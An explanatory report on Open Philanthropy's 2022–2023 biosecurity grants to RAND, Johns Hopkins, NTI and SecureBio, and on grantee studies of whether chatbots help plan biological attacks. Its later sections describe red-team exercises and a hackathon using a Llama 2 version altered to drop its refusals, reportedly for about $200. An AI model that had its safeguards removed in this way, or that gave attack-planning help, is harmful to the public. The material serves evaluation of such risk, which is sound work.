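# Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants in 2022 and 2023 and the early study of AI-enabled biological risk

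## Open Philanthropy, its biosecurity programme and how it published grants

Open Philanthropy was an American organisation that researched and recommended charitable grants, mostly using money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. One of its main causes was biosecurity, the work of preventing or containing dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. In 2022 and 2023 its staff recommended large grants to RAND, a policy research institute; the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank; the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction; and SecureBio, a smaller biosecurity nonprofit. Chatbots improved quickly over the same period, and several of these organisations soon published work on whether AI could help someone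 make a biological weapon.

The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the money produced the research. Judging whether it did depends largely on how Open Philanthropy gave money and how much it told the public about each grant.

### Who decided and who paid

According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that the couple had given more than $4 billion with the organisation's help by the time it was renamed. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, they provided most of the money for its grants and running costs, and both sat on the board of the company that employed its grantmaking staff.

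Good Ventures had no full-time staff. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the communications director wrote that Open Philanthropy had worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". In 2023, Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants across all causes on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

Most of the public entries begin with the word "recommended", which has a legal meaning. Open Philanthropy recommended grants to outside funders such as Good Ventures, which made their own legal checks and paid. It described a process that usually began with an hour-long phone call and no formal application. A staff member called the grant investigator then developed a proposal with the recipient, which took one to three months, or six to nine months or more for large or complicated projects. The investigator wrote up the case for senior leadership,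 who decided whether to back it before the recommendation went to a funder. Of more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, over 99.5% went through, so in practice its staff made the choice.

The decision on a grant often lay with one program officer. Helen Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* set out a 2017 rule for the program officers who ran each cause. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Up to 10% did not have to meet either test.

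After a grant was paid, the investigator checked in with the recipient about every six months, by phone or with a form. For most grants, these check-ins replaced formal reports. The internal case for a grant and the notes from the check-ins are the documents most likely to show whether anyone expected work on AI, but neither is public.

### The biosecurity programme

In early 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among the global catastrophic risks it had considered, which also included AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Its staff thought that only AI might pose a greater threat of massively disrupting civilisation. They also saw an opening for a private funder, because governments spent heavily on biosecurity but philanthropists spent little, and because some measures would help against both natural pandemics and the engineered ones they feared in the future.

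The programme's target was global catastrophic biological risk. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins center defined this in 2017 as the risk of a sudden and widespread disaster that governments and the private sector could not control even together. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on the duties of states, repeats their definition. A bad flu season falls far short of that threshold, which explains the programme's interest in deliberate misuse of biology at a time when most public health money went elsewhere.

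Jaime Yassif, who came from the US Department of Defense, was the first program officer. According to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, Yassif recommended and managed $40 million in biosecurity grants, then moved to NTI. NTI announced Yassif's arrival in the same notice as a $1.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which would pay for the projects Yassif was to carry out there.

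Andrew Snyder-Beattie led the programme throughout the period this report covers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* page, he spent five years at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre, and is an alumnus of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative at Johns Hopkins. He later investigated a grant that helped fund that initiative.

This is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that the funder and its grantees knew each other well and shared many concerns before any chatbot was on the market. Any later agreement between them about AI is therefore weak evidence that the grants caused it.

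Open Philanthropy's *Executive Assistant, Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a job notice written after COVID-19 began, described a five-person team that supported work such as disease surveillance, the governance of research open to misuse, and policy development. AI was not yet prominent in how the team described itself. By 2025, a recruitment post, *Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, included work on the overlap between AI and catastrophic biological risk.

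### What an entry contains, and how far it lets anyone trace the money

Until the renaming, Open Philanthropy kept one public grants database for all its causes. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area (the programme responsible), amount and date. Most titles linked to a page with a short description and sometimes the investigator's name.

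According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, the communications team drafted these descriptions, the investigator approved them, and the recipient sometimes suggested corrections. Nearly all grants got a page, though some pages appeared late and a few never appeared, for reasons of safety, privacy or impact. Impact was a concern, for example, when a recipient worked on a contentious political issue and its opponents might use the information. A missing entry therefore does not prove that there was no grant.

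The amounts could also change. Open Philanthropy lists its 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins at $20,192,755, with a note that it updated the figure in July 2022. Good Ventures lists the same grant at $19.5 million in its *CHS* entry.

What decides how far a reader can follow the money is the kind of grant:

- A project grant pays for a named piece of work. The database has one to the University of Pretoria for a study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect shared rooms. Anyone can look for that study and see whether it came out.
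- General support pays for whatever the recipient does. SecureBio received money under that title as well as separate money for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which monitors for new pathogens. General support contributes a little to everything an organisation publishes, and the entry alone can't tie it to any one paper.
- A gift at a president's discretion leaves the choice to one person at the recipient. RAND received its money this way.

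The RAND gifts show how awkward the tracing can get. Open Philanthropy recommended one to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who put it towards biosecurity: policy and technical research, and training people for the field. Snyder-Beattie had recommended the gift, so the subject can hardly have come as a surprise, but the entry names no study. Open Philanthropy made another gift at Matheny's discretion under its AI programme, for technology policy training and a research fund, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* entry for October 2023 records a further one, also under AI. A RAND study of AI and biological weapons would fit either programme. (Toner also used the word "discretionary", but for grants that an Open Philanthropy officer could approve with little review. That has nothing to do with the recipient's freedom to spend.)

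Even a project grant's effect can be hard to trace. If the organisation would have done the project anyway, the grant frees up its other money, and the grant's real effect is whatever that money then funds.

### The earlier grants

The best example of how this worked is from January 2017, when the programme recommended $16 million over three years to the Johns Hopkins center, its largest biosecurity grant up to then. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) is a long page that gives the reasons for the grant, a rough budget and a list of risks. The money was "mostly unrestricted". The center relied heavily on government grants and contracts, which Open Philanthropy thought took up senior staff's time and made them less free to speak candidly.

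The grant was worth roughly $5.3 million a year. About $1.5 million of that would pay for staff time, so that people could drop projects they thought less important. Another $1.3 million or so would partly replace money from the center's previous home, the medical group UPMC, and the rest would go to new staff and direct project costs. Open Philanthropy expected the center's annual budget to rise by $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to about $8 million, so about half of the grant would replace other income. Open Philanthropy would then provide about two-thirds of the center's budget.

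Dependence on that scale could give a funder influence without any written condition. According to the grant page, the center planned to spend about a third of its funding and staff time on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy cared about those risks more than the center did, and recorded this as a risk to the grant. It did not consider this a major risk, because it planned to work with the center on choosing projects and the center was open to its input. This is direct evidence that Open Philanthropy expected a say in the center's agenda, but it is not evidence about AI, which does not appear in the page's reasoning.

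Open Philanthropy gave similar detail about NTI's first large grant, $6 million over three years from October 2017. Its *Nuclear Threat Initiative* page lists about $2.1 million for staff, $2.65 million for direct project costs, $500,000 for overhead and $750,000 for ideas that might come up along the way. The planned projects included biosecurity work in China, international norms for research open to misuse, and disease surveillance. The main worry was whether NTI could hire fast enough to do it all.

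Open Philanthropy's later grant entries gave shorter explanations. The 2019 Johns Hopkins grant, about $20.2 million over three years, was larger than the one before it, but its entry has only a few sentences on what the money was for. The same is true of the entry for the $8 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended for NTI in 2020, and of the entries from 2022 and 2023. The entry for the Johns Hopkins center's $10 million grant in 2023 states briefly that the money supports the center's biosecurity work. It includes no budget, list of projects or account of what might go wrong.

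Open Philanthropy announced in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, that it would no longer write up every grant in detail, which counts against reading its short entries as a sign that it had something to hide about AI. The announcement came in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, by co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016). The long pages of 2017 were already exceptions, written for grants that staff thought worth explaining. Karnofsky gave time as one reason for the change, since two blog posts on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours. He also worried that publishing grantees' plans in policy areas would help their opponents, which is a more troubling reason for anyone trying to judge influence on policy.

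Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups were also short in other areas. A February 2024 forum post calling for it to explain its large grants at greater length covered the largest grant in each of 30 areas. The main text was a single paragraph for 23 of them, though the average grant was about $14 million.

### AI-enabled biological risk and the timeline

AI-enabled biological risk is the added danger of biological harm from what AI systems let people know or do. In June 2023, Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, published *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, which separated two kinds of AI system. Much of the later discussion follows this distinction.

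Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are trained on text. They can pull together scattered knowledge, explain it to a beginner, and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. In time they might guide laboratory work or direct laboratory robots. Sandbrink thought the danger from LLMs was mainly that more people might become able to do what a few experts can already do.

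Biological design tools are trained on biological data, and scientists use them to design proteins and other molecules. They mostly help people who are already skilled. In 2023 they could design only proteins with fairly simple, single functions, but Sandbrink thought that later tools might increase the maximum possible harm by enabling pathogens worse than any found in nature. In his most serious scenario, chatbots help people use advanced design tools that they could not otherwise use.

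How much AI adds to biological risk depends largely on what stops people now. A chatbot might supply missing information, but whether it could make up for a lack of practical skill depends on the skill. Sandbrink thought that AI might do little to help with physical technique, such as handling a pipette. But laboratory work also requires small adjustments that nobody writes down and know-how from several specialisms, and a good AI assistant might supply some of both.

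He called the risks "still largely speculative" and left open whether the chatbots of the time were better than a search engine for learning such things. He asked for careful studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with the internet alone. He also wanted mandatory DNA synthesis screening, which would require companies that make DNA to order to check orders and customers, since a design has to be physically made before it can hurt anyone.

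Sandbrink, whose paper is an early and useful overview of the subject, also states in his acknowledgements that Open Philanthropy funded his doctoral research. That doesn't show whether anyone at Open Philanthropy suggested the subject to him.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023. The Johns Hopkins grants of 2017 and 2019 and the NTI grants of 2017 and 2020 came before both releases and ran for three years each. The 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins would therefore have been due for renewal around 2022, and the 2020 grant to NTI around 2023, regardless of OpenAI's releases. A large grant could take six to nine months or more to investigate, so Open Philanthropy may have started investigating a grant dated early 2023 before ChatGPT was released.

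## The 2022 and 2023 grants as recorded in the database

Open Philanthropy's public entries for its 2022 and 2023 biosecurity grants to RAND, Johns Hopkins, NTI and SecureBio contain nothing about AI. This is only weak evidence against the idea that it made the grants to get research on AI and biological weapons, because the entries are only a few sentences long and most of the purposes in them are broad enough to cover such research.

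The main grants from 2022 and 2023 are listed below, largest first. Several run for two or three years, so the amounts are not annual spending.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $5.3 million | Coworking space for biosecurity |
| 2022 | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $5.2 million | US biodefence policy |
| 2022 | Alvea | $5 million | Vaccine development |
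| 2022 | Good Forever Foundation | $4.9 million | Regranting to biosecurity projects |
| 2022 | Johns Hopkins | $3.9 million | Degree programme |
| June 2022 | Columbia University | $3.2 million | Research on far-UVC light |
| Early 2022 | Nigerian Institute of Medical Research | $2.9 million | Trial of smaller COVID-19 vaccine doses |
| January 2022 | Technology policy fellows and their hosts | $2.9 million | Fellowships in AI or biosecurity policy |
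| December 2022 | MIT Media Lab | $2.6 million | Biosecurity work |
| January 2022 | Various students | $2.4 million | Biosecurity scholarships |
| November 2022 | SecureBio | $1,420,937 | Research on risks from advanced biotechnology |
| May 2023 | RAND | $16.5 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| March 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $10 million | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemic risks |
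| April 2023 | NTI | $7,831,500 | Gene synthesis, biological weapons policy, field-building |
| Mid-2023 | Exscientia | $2.3 million | Antiviral drug research |
| Mid-2023 | Eradivir | $1 million | Influenza drug |
| Mid-2023 | World Health Organization | $900,000 | Responsible life sciences research |
| August 2023 | SecureBio | $570,000 | Early warning of new pathogens |

The 2022 grants in the table add up to about $39.7 million and the 2023 grants to about $39.1 million. Neither figure is a full total for the year, because the table leaves out many smaller grants and Open Philanthropy recorded its biosecurity grants on more than one list. A separate list for laboratory research, *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, includes $2.5 million to Harvard in 2022 for antivirals, and about $3 million to three recipients for work on henipaviruses, a group of deadly bat viruses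 that includes Nipah. One of the three, the University of Utah, received a second henipavirus grant in 2024, which is on the ordinary biosecurity list. The total for a single focus area therefore depends on when the science grants moved between lists.

### What the money was for

Sorting the grants in the table by purpose takes some judgement, since NTI's grant, for example, was partly for training people. Roughly, the money divides like this:

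| Purpose | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and community | $14.5 million | none |
| Medicines and vaccines | $7.9 million | $3.3 million |
| Policy | $5.2 million | $8.7 million |
| Protective technology | $3.2 million | none |
| Detection | none | $0.6 million |
| Broad or mixed | $8.9 million | $26.5 million |

The zeros are a little misleading because smaller grants fill some of the gaps. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Fellowships* records $520,252 in January 2023 for people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy also recommended $165,000 for an event where several dozen experts would draw up a research agenda on far-UVC light. In October 2023 it recommended $400,000 to Convergent Research for far-UVC, disease surveillance and better protective equipment, according to *Convergent Research — Biosecurity Projects*, a copy of the entry on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant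 records.

In 2022 most of the money went to things an outsider could identify afterwards, such as an office, a vaccine company or a degree. The entry for the Columbia grant is among the most specific. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant paid for tests of far-UVC against various viruses and fungi, and for direct measurement of whether the light reduces airborne transmission between hosts, since killing germs in the air may not be enough to do so.

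In 2023 RAND and the Johns Hopkins center received about two-thirds of the money in the table, both for biosecurity in general. The database is therefore least informative for 2023, the year that matters most to the question about AI.

The older grantees received no more in 2023 than before, though they might have received more if alarm about chatbots had driven the grants. The Johns Hopkins center got $10 million for three years, about half of what it had received for the three years from 2019, and the $3.9 million for the degree programme does not make up the difference. NTI got $7.8 million for three years, slightly less than its $8 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy noted that it had also supported NTI in December 2021. These look like ordinary renewals. The exception is RAND, whose grant is the largest in the table and whose entry mentions no earlier biosecurity support.

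### Looking for AI in the entries

The lack of any mention of AI is more significant in some entries than in others. Open Philanthropy's brief description of the 2023 Johns Hopkins grant leaves out almost everything the center does, so the omission of AI is no surprise.

NTI's entry is more useful because it lists priorities: making gene synthesis safer worldwide, strengthening the international regime against biological weapons, and building the field. Gene synthesis is also relevant to AI-enabled biological risk, but biosecurity specialists had worried about it for years before ChatGPT, so the list is mild evidence that AI was not a main reason for the grant.

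Open Philanthropy described SecureBio's November 2022 grant as being for "reducing risks from advanced biotechnology", which could include a study of chatbots and pathogens. But it is unlikely that anyone had a study of ChatGPT in mind, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month and Open Philanthropy usually spent at least one month investigating a grant.

The other biosecurity entries add little about AI. Open Philanthropy's list of 25 grants from mid-2023 to early 2025 includes further money for several recipients from the table: $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, $264,000 for the MIT Media Lab and $86,981 for a Johns Hopkins scholars programme. None of the 25 titles refers to AI. One recipient on the list, Global Shield, was funded under the AI focus area, but for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. Two entries for smaller biosecurity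 grants do not mention AI either. They are Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop*, which was for congressional staff, and Open Philanthropy's *Tyler Whitmer Scoping Work for Biosecurity Legal Research*.

A search of the AI grants also turns up very little about biology. In mid-2023 Open Philanthropy's AI programme funded training for AI safety researchers and advocacy on AI safety policy, but the grant titles don't mention biology. A keyword search produces a false match from March 2023, a $239,000 grant for an AI safety fellowship run by a group called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* also lists a $34,000 grant for litigation research from February 2023 under AI, biosecurity and farm animal welfare. These shared labels don't show that the grant was about AI-enabled biological risk, and the same caution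 applies to any other grant labelled both AI and biosecurity.

### The first entries to name both

The earliest dated entry from these two years that mentions both AI and biosecurity is from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the Technology Policy Fellowship, which gave fellows training and mentoring, then a full-time placement in "AI or biosecurity policy". Open Philanthropy's call for applicants offered placements of six or twelve months in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. One of the 2022 fellows, Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, went to the Center for Health Security.

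Open Philanthropy regarded AI and biotechnology as the two technologies most in need of good policy people, and it used a single programme to train people to work on one or the other. This brought people from both fields together before chatbots became a public issue, which may well have helped later work on the overlap. It isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy was funding such work in 2022.

A $25,000 biosecurity grant to Cate Hall for self-study on "artificial intelligence and biological risks" also seems to refer to two separate fields rather than their overlap, since Open Philanthropy said Hall was planning a career change into one of them.

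An older grant did connect AI and biology, though for defence. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $440,525 to a new organisation called Altruistic Technology Labs. According to Longterm Wiki's *Altruistic Technology Labs — Work on Biological Risk Prevention*, the organisation's projects included using machine learning to work out who probably made a piece of engineered DNA from its sequence, which could help catch an attacker. Open Philanthropy's interest in AI and biology therefore predates ChatGPT.

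The first entry for testing how well language models do biology dates from March 2024, when Open Philanthropy recommended $2,946,250 over two years to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems to carry out scientific research. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* gives the date, and Open Philanthropy's *Future House Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* lists the grant under AI. The money came through an open call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and the entry has nothing about weapons. Grantees had published their first experiments on chatbots and biological attacks before March 2024, so those experiments can't have resulted from this grant.

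Open Philanthropy has since changed its name and the way it publicly describes its biosecurity programme. It now warns on the programme's page that advances in biotechnology and AI could make future biological risks worse than natural diseases. However, its examples of grantees' work do not include AI research. They are respirators, pathogen sequencing, far-UVC light, weapons norms, oversight of risky research and DNA synthesis screening. The programme has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million.

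### SecureBio's grants, one by one

SecureBio's funding is the most useful to trace, because SecureBio worked on AI and Open Philanthropy eventually gave it grants with "AI" in the title.

The first grant, in November 2022, was $1,420,937 over three years, or about $474,000 a year. It would have lasted until late 2025, so it was available while SecureBio was beginning to study chatbots. The August 2023 grant was much narrower. It supported a pathogen early warning project that was led by Jeff Kaufman and has no obvious connection with AI.

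In November 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million over three years in general support for SecureBio. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* describes the organisation as developing technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* lists a further $3.43 million in February 2025 for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, to expand sequencing and research on early warning.

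The first grant with "AI" in its title was made in March 2025, for $37,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, the grant paid for a study of how a group of experts performs on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of what AI systems know about virology. A model that beats one virologist may still do worse than several working together, so the group's score gives a fairer idea of what the model adds. A separate grant of $18,550 paid for an online dashboard of AI models' results on biology tests.

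These six grants total about $9.5 million, of which the two with AI in the title account for $55,550, or 0.6%. Open Philanthropy probably paid for more of SecureBio's AI work than those two grants covered. SecureBio already had the virology test when it received the $37,000, so somebody had paid the staff who built it. The 2022 research grant and the 2024 general support are both plausible sources, but other funders could have contributed too, and the database entries don't show how the cost was divided.

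The recorded amounts can also change. Open Philanthropy first listed the early warning grant at $340,000. The later version lists $570,000, with a note from Open Philanthropy that it updated the amount in October 2024, but the extra $230,000 still appears under August 2023. This change doesn't affect the question about AI because the project is so specific, but a similar change to a RAND grant might.

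### RAND's gifts from two programmes

RAND received three grants in 2023, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The AI programme gave $5.5 million in April and $10.5 million in October, and the biosecurity programme made a grant in May that is now recorded as $16.5 million. The three grants total $32.5 million, split almost evenly between the two programmes.

The entries for the AI gifts do not mention biology, nor does the entry for the biosecurity gift mention AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that the October money went to technology policy training and a research fund, as the April gift did, and also to RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China. The fund was for emerging technology and security, so it could have paid for work on biological weapons.

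Open Philanthropy's stated reason for the April gift was largely Matheny himself. It wrote that it had been impressed by his earlier work on technology and security, including at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and in the White House. This suggests Open Philanthropy was backing his judgement more than a particular project. If so, it may not have known in detail what studies it was paying for, although it would have had a good idea of his interests.

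The reported figure for the biosecurity gift was $10 million in October 2023. By May 2024 Open Philanthropy showed $14 million, with no note that the amount had changed, and it later raised the figure to $16.5 million. The increases have at least two possible explanations. Open Philanthropy may have added new money to an old entry, as it seems to have done for SecureBio, or it may have promised a larger sum at the start and recorded it in stages.

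RAND published its first results on chatbots and biological attacks in October 2023. If the additional $6.5 million was new money, it came too late to pay for that work, and the work's success might even have been a reason for giving more. The entry now shows $16.5 million under May 2023, so a reader might conclude that all of it came before the research. Counting RAND at $10 million rather than $16.5 million also lowers the 2023 total in the table to $32.6 million, well below the total for 2022.

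RAND's gifts after those of 2023 came from the AI programme. They included gifts of $6 million, $5 million and $2.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists $10 million more in September 2025. RAND does not appear among the 25 biosecurity grants that Open Philanthropy listed from mid-2023 to early 2025. If the biosecurity programme sent RAND more money in that time, the only public evidence is the increase in the figure in the May 2023 entry.

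## Grantees' experiments on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks

Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers at SecureBio, the MIT Media Lab and RAND, which all had biosecurity grants from Open Philanthropy, published three studies of whether chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack. The two MIT and SecureBio studies did not test whether a chatbot helped more than the internet did. RAND's study did, and found no measurable difference. In one of the papers, the researchers named Open Philanthropy as their funder, which the grants database does not show.

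### Two exercises at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise from an MIT course. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate-level science training, asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and could also use several weaker chatbots and, on their own devices, search engines. The paper is based on what each group reported finding.

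Within an hour, the chatbots named four viruses that experts consider possible pandemic threats and outlined how scientists produce viruses. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

That is a large claim to base on an hour's work by about ten people. Soice and colleagues called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that they had not repeated prompts or kept detailed records. It involved no laboratory work. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risk, so they probably knew better than most beginners what to ask. Soice and colleagues also wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably help a non-expert cause a pandemic, though they attributed this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about viruses.

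*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, for a hackathon with two versions of Meta's Llama 2. One was the standard chat version, and outside developers had altered the other so that it no longer refused requests.

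The organisers told participants to pose as attackers seeking a historical influenza virus, and to make their intentions obvious. They reasoned that even a model with imperfect safeguards should refuse a plainly malicious request, so the standard version could stand in for a future model with good safeguards. They chose a virus unlikely to cause a pandemic today, since most people have some immunity to its descendants.

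The standard version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of the information an attacker would need. No participant obtained all of it in one to three hours, though one came very close. The researchers then asked the altered model for the information participants had missed, and got it every time. This was much easier for them than it would be for a beginner, because they already knew what to ask and which answers were wrong. The participants lost considerable time to facts and references that the model had made up.

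The hackathon is good evidence that removing a model's safeguards makes it more willing to help and costs very little. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of removing them at about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the model. But the hackathon compared two versions of one model, so it could not measure how much either version helped beyond what a web search provides.

### Why a comparison group matters

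Uplift is how much a chatbot helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone, so measuring it requires a comparison group that has only the internet. If six out of ten people with a chatbot find some piece of information, the chatbot has added a lot when only one out of ten people in the comparison group finds it, and nothing when six do. The two groups also have to be alike, and researchers usually ensure this by assigning people at random.

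In *Propaganda or Science*, a November 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) pointed out that neither MIT study had a comparison group that used the internet without a chatbot. 1a3orn reported finding most of the alarming information from the class exercise with a handful of web searches. The missing comparison mattered because policy papers were already citing that exercise as evidence of danger. 1a3orn also suspected that Open Philanthropy had got the conclusions it wanted, but the objection about comparison groups holds regardless of the funder's motives.

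1a3orn also wanted evidence that a lack of information, and not the practical work that Sandbrink had discussed, is what stops attackers.

Gopal and colleagues replied that their claim was mainly about future models. In a revised version of their paper, they wrote that current LLMs, and especially future ones, make it quicker and easier to understand a complex subject and judge whether an idea would work. They added that they were not claiming LLMs provide information people can't get elsewhere. The team had considered including an internet-only group but decided against it. One member later agreed that such a group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the paper did not show that existing open-weight models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

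This reply turns the paper's conclusion into a forecast, which the hackathon does little to support because it tested one model once. A forecast would need evidence of a trend, such as results from the same test on a series of models. A reader commenting on *Propaganda or Science* offered a better argument, that AI models good enough at biology to help cure cancer will probably also be good enough to help someone make a weapon. That is a sensible reason to expect uplift eventually, but it doesn't depend on the hackathon.

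### RAND's red-team study

RAND did include an internet-only group in its red-team exercise, in which people played attackers. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, worked in 15 teams of three.

The main comparison involved 12 of the teams and four scenarios, each with a different imaginary attacker, such as a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan of attack, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

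Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two kinds of score into a measure of viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that scores well in one respect and very badly in the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while one with two scores of 3 gets 3.

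| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either LLM | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with chatbots did slightly worse on average, but if chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans reached the range that RAND called satisfactory.

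This result does not show that chatbots have no effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample was large enough to detect a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. The study could easily have missed a half-point improvement in the plans.

Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Scores in the main comparison ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. One internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario, and with only four such teams, one odd plan can shift the average. Scores varied even more among three extra teams, all with chatbots. Two that knew little about biology or LLMs scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, highly experienced with LLMs, scored 5.24, the best of all 15, but RAND attributed that score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers.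 The experts also didn't discuss that team's plan as a group, and the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average after group discussion.

Refusals also affected the result. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so the teams using it went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. RAND was therefore testing chatbots with their summer 2023 safeguards on, and its result is compatible with what Gopal and colleagues found using a model without safeguards.

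RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the LLMs of the time. Its researchers also read the chat logs and found nothing that gave the teams a meaningful advantage, which supports the conclusion better than the scores do. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had overstated its case because it had tested only the writing of plans. Walsh also objected that RAND did not name the chatbots, which makes the result hard to compare with others. Another objection was that a single score can hide important differences in why plans failed.

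Walsh's point about sample size is a stronger criticism of OpenAI's own study of GPT-4, which Walsh also reviewed, than of RAND's. With many more teams, the same difference in scores in RAND's main comparison could have been statistically significant, but it would have meant that chatbots made the plans worse. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift", and the difference would have counted as significant without a statistical correction that critics disputed.

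### What the papers disclose about funding

Soice and colleagues did not name a funder for the class exercise. Two of the five authors worked at both SecureBio and the MIT Media Lab, so Open Philanthropy's grants may have paid for some of their time. But a one-hour class costs very little, and nothing in the paper shows that either grant was needed for it.

The hackathon paper has the clearest link to Open Philanthropy. Gopal and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgements that "Funding was provided by Open Philanthropy," but did not name a grant or an amount. Most of them worked at SecureBio, the MIT Media Lab or both, and each organisation had received a biosecurity grant in late 2022 for purposes broad enough to cover the work. If the money came from either grant, Open Philanthropy paid for AI research through a grant whose public entry does not mention AI, and other grants whose entries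 don't mention AI could have funded such research too.

RAND's funding statement is vaguer. Mouton and colleagues credited "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", which could include Open Philanthropy's gifts but does not name them. They also thanked Jason Matheny, who decided how RAND spent Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts, for emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risks. The chat logs show that teams were at work by mid-August, three months after the biosecurity gift. Open Philanthropy's money therefore quite likely helped pay for the study, but these documents do not prove it.

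### Tests and trials since 2025

In 2025 SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well AI models answer difficult questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. To score on a question, a person or model must pick out every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. The experts got about 22% of the questions right.

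METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that the test cost about $0.4 million (METR 2026), far more than Open Philanthropy's two grants to SecureBio for AI work.

A high score on the test doesn't mean that a model can guide someone through an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by that AI model's developers, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A high score also doesn't show whether a beginner could get the same answers from the model.

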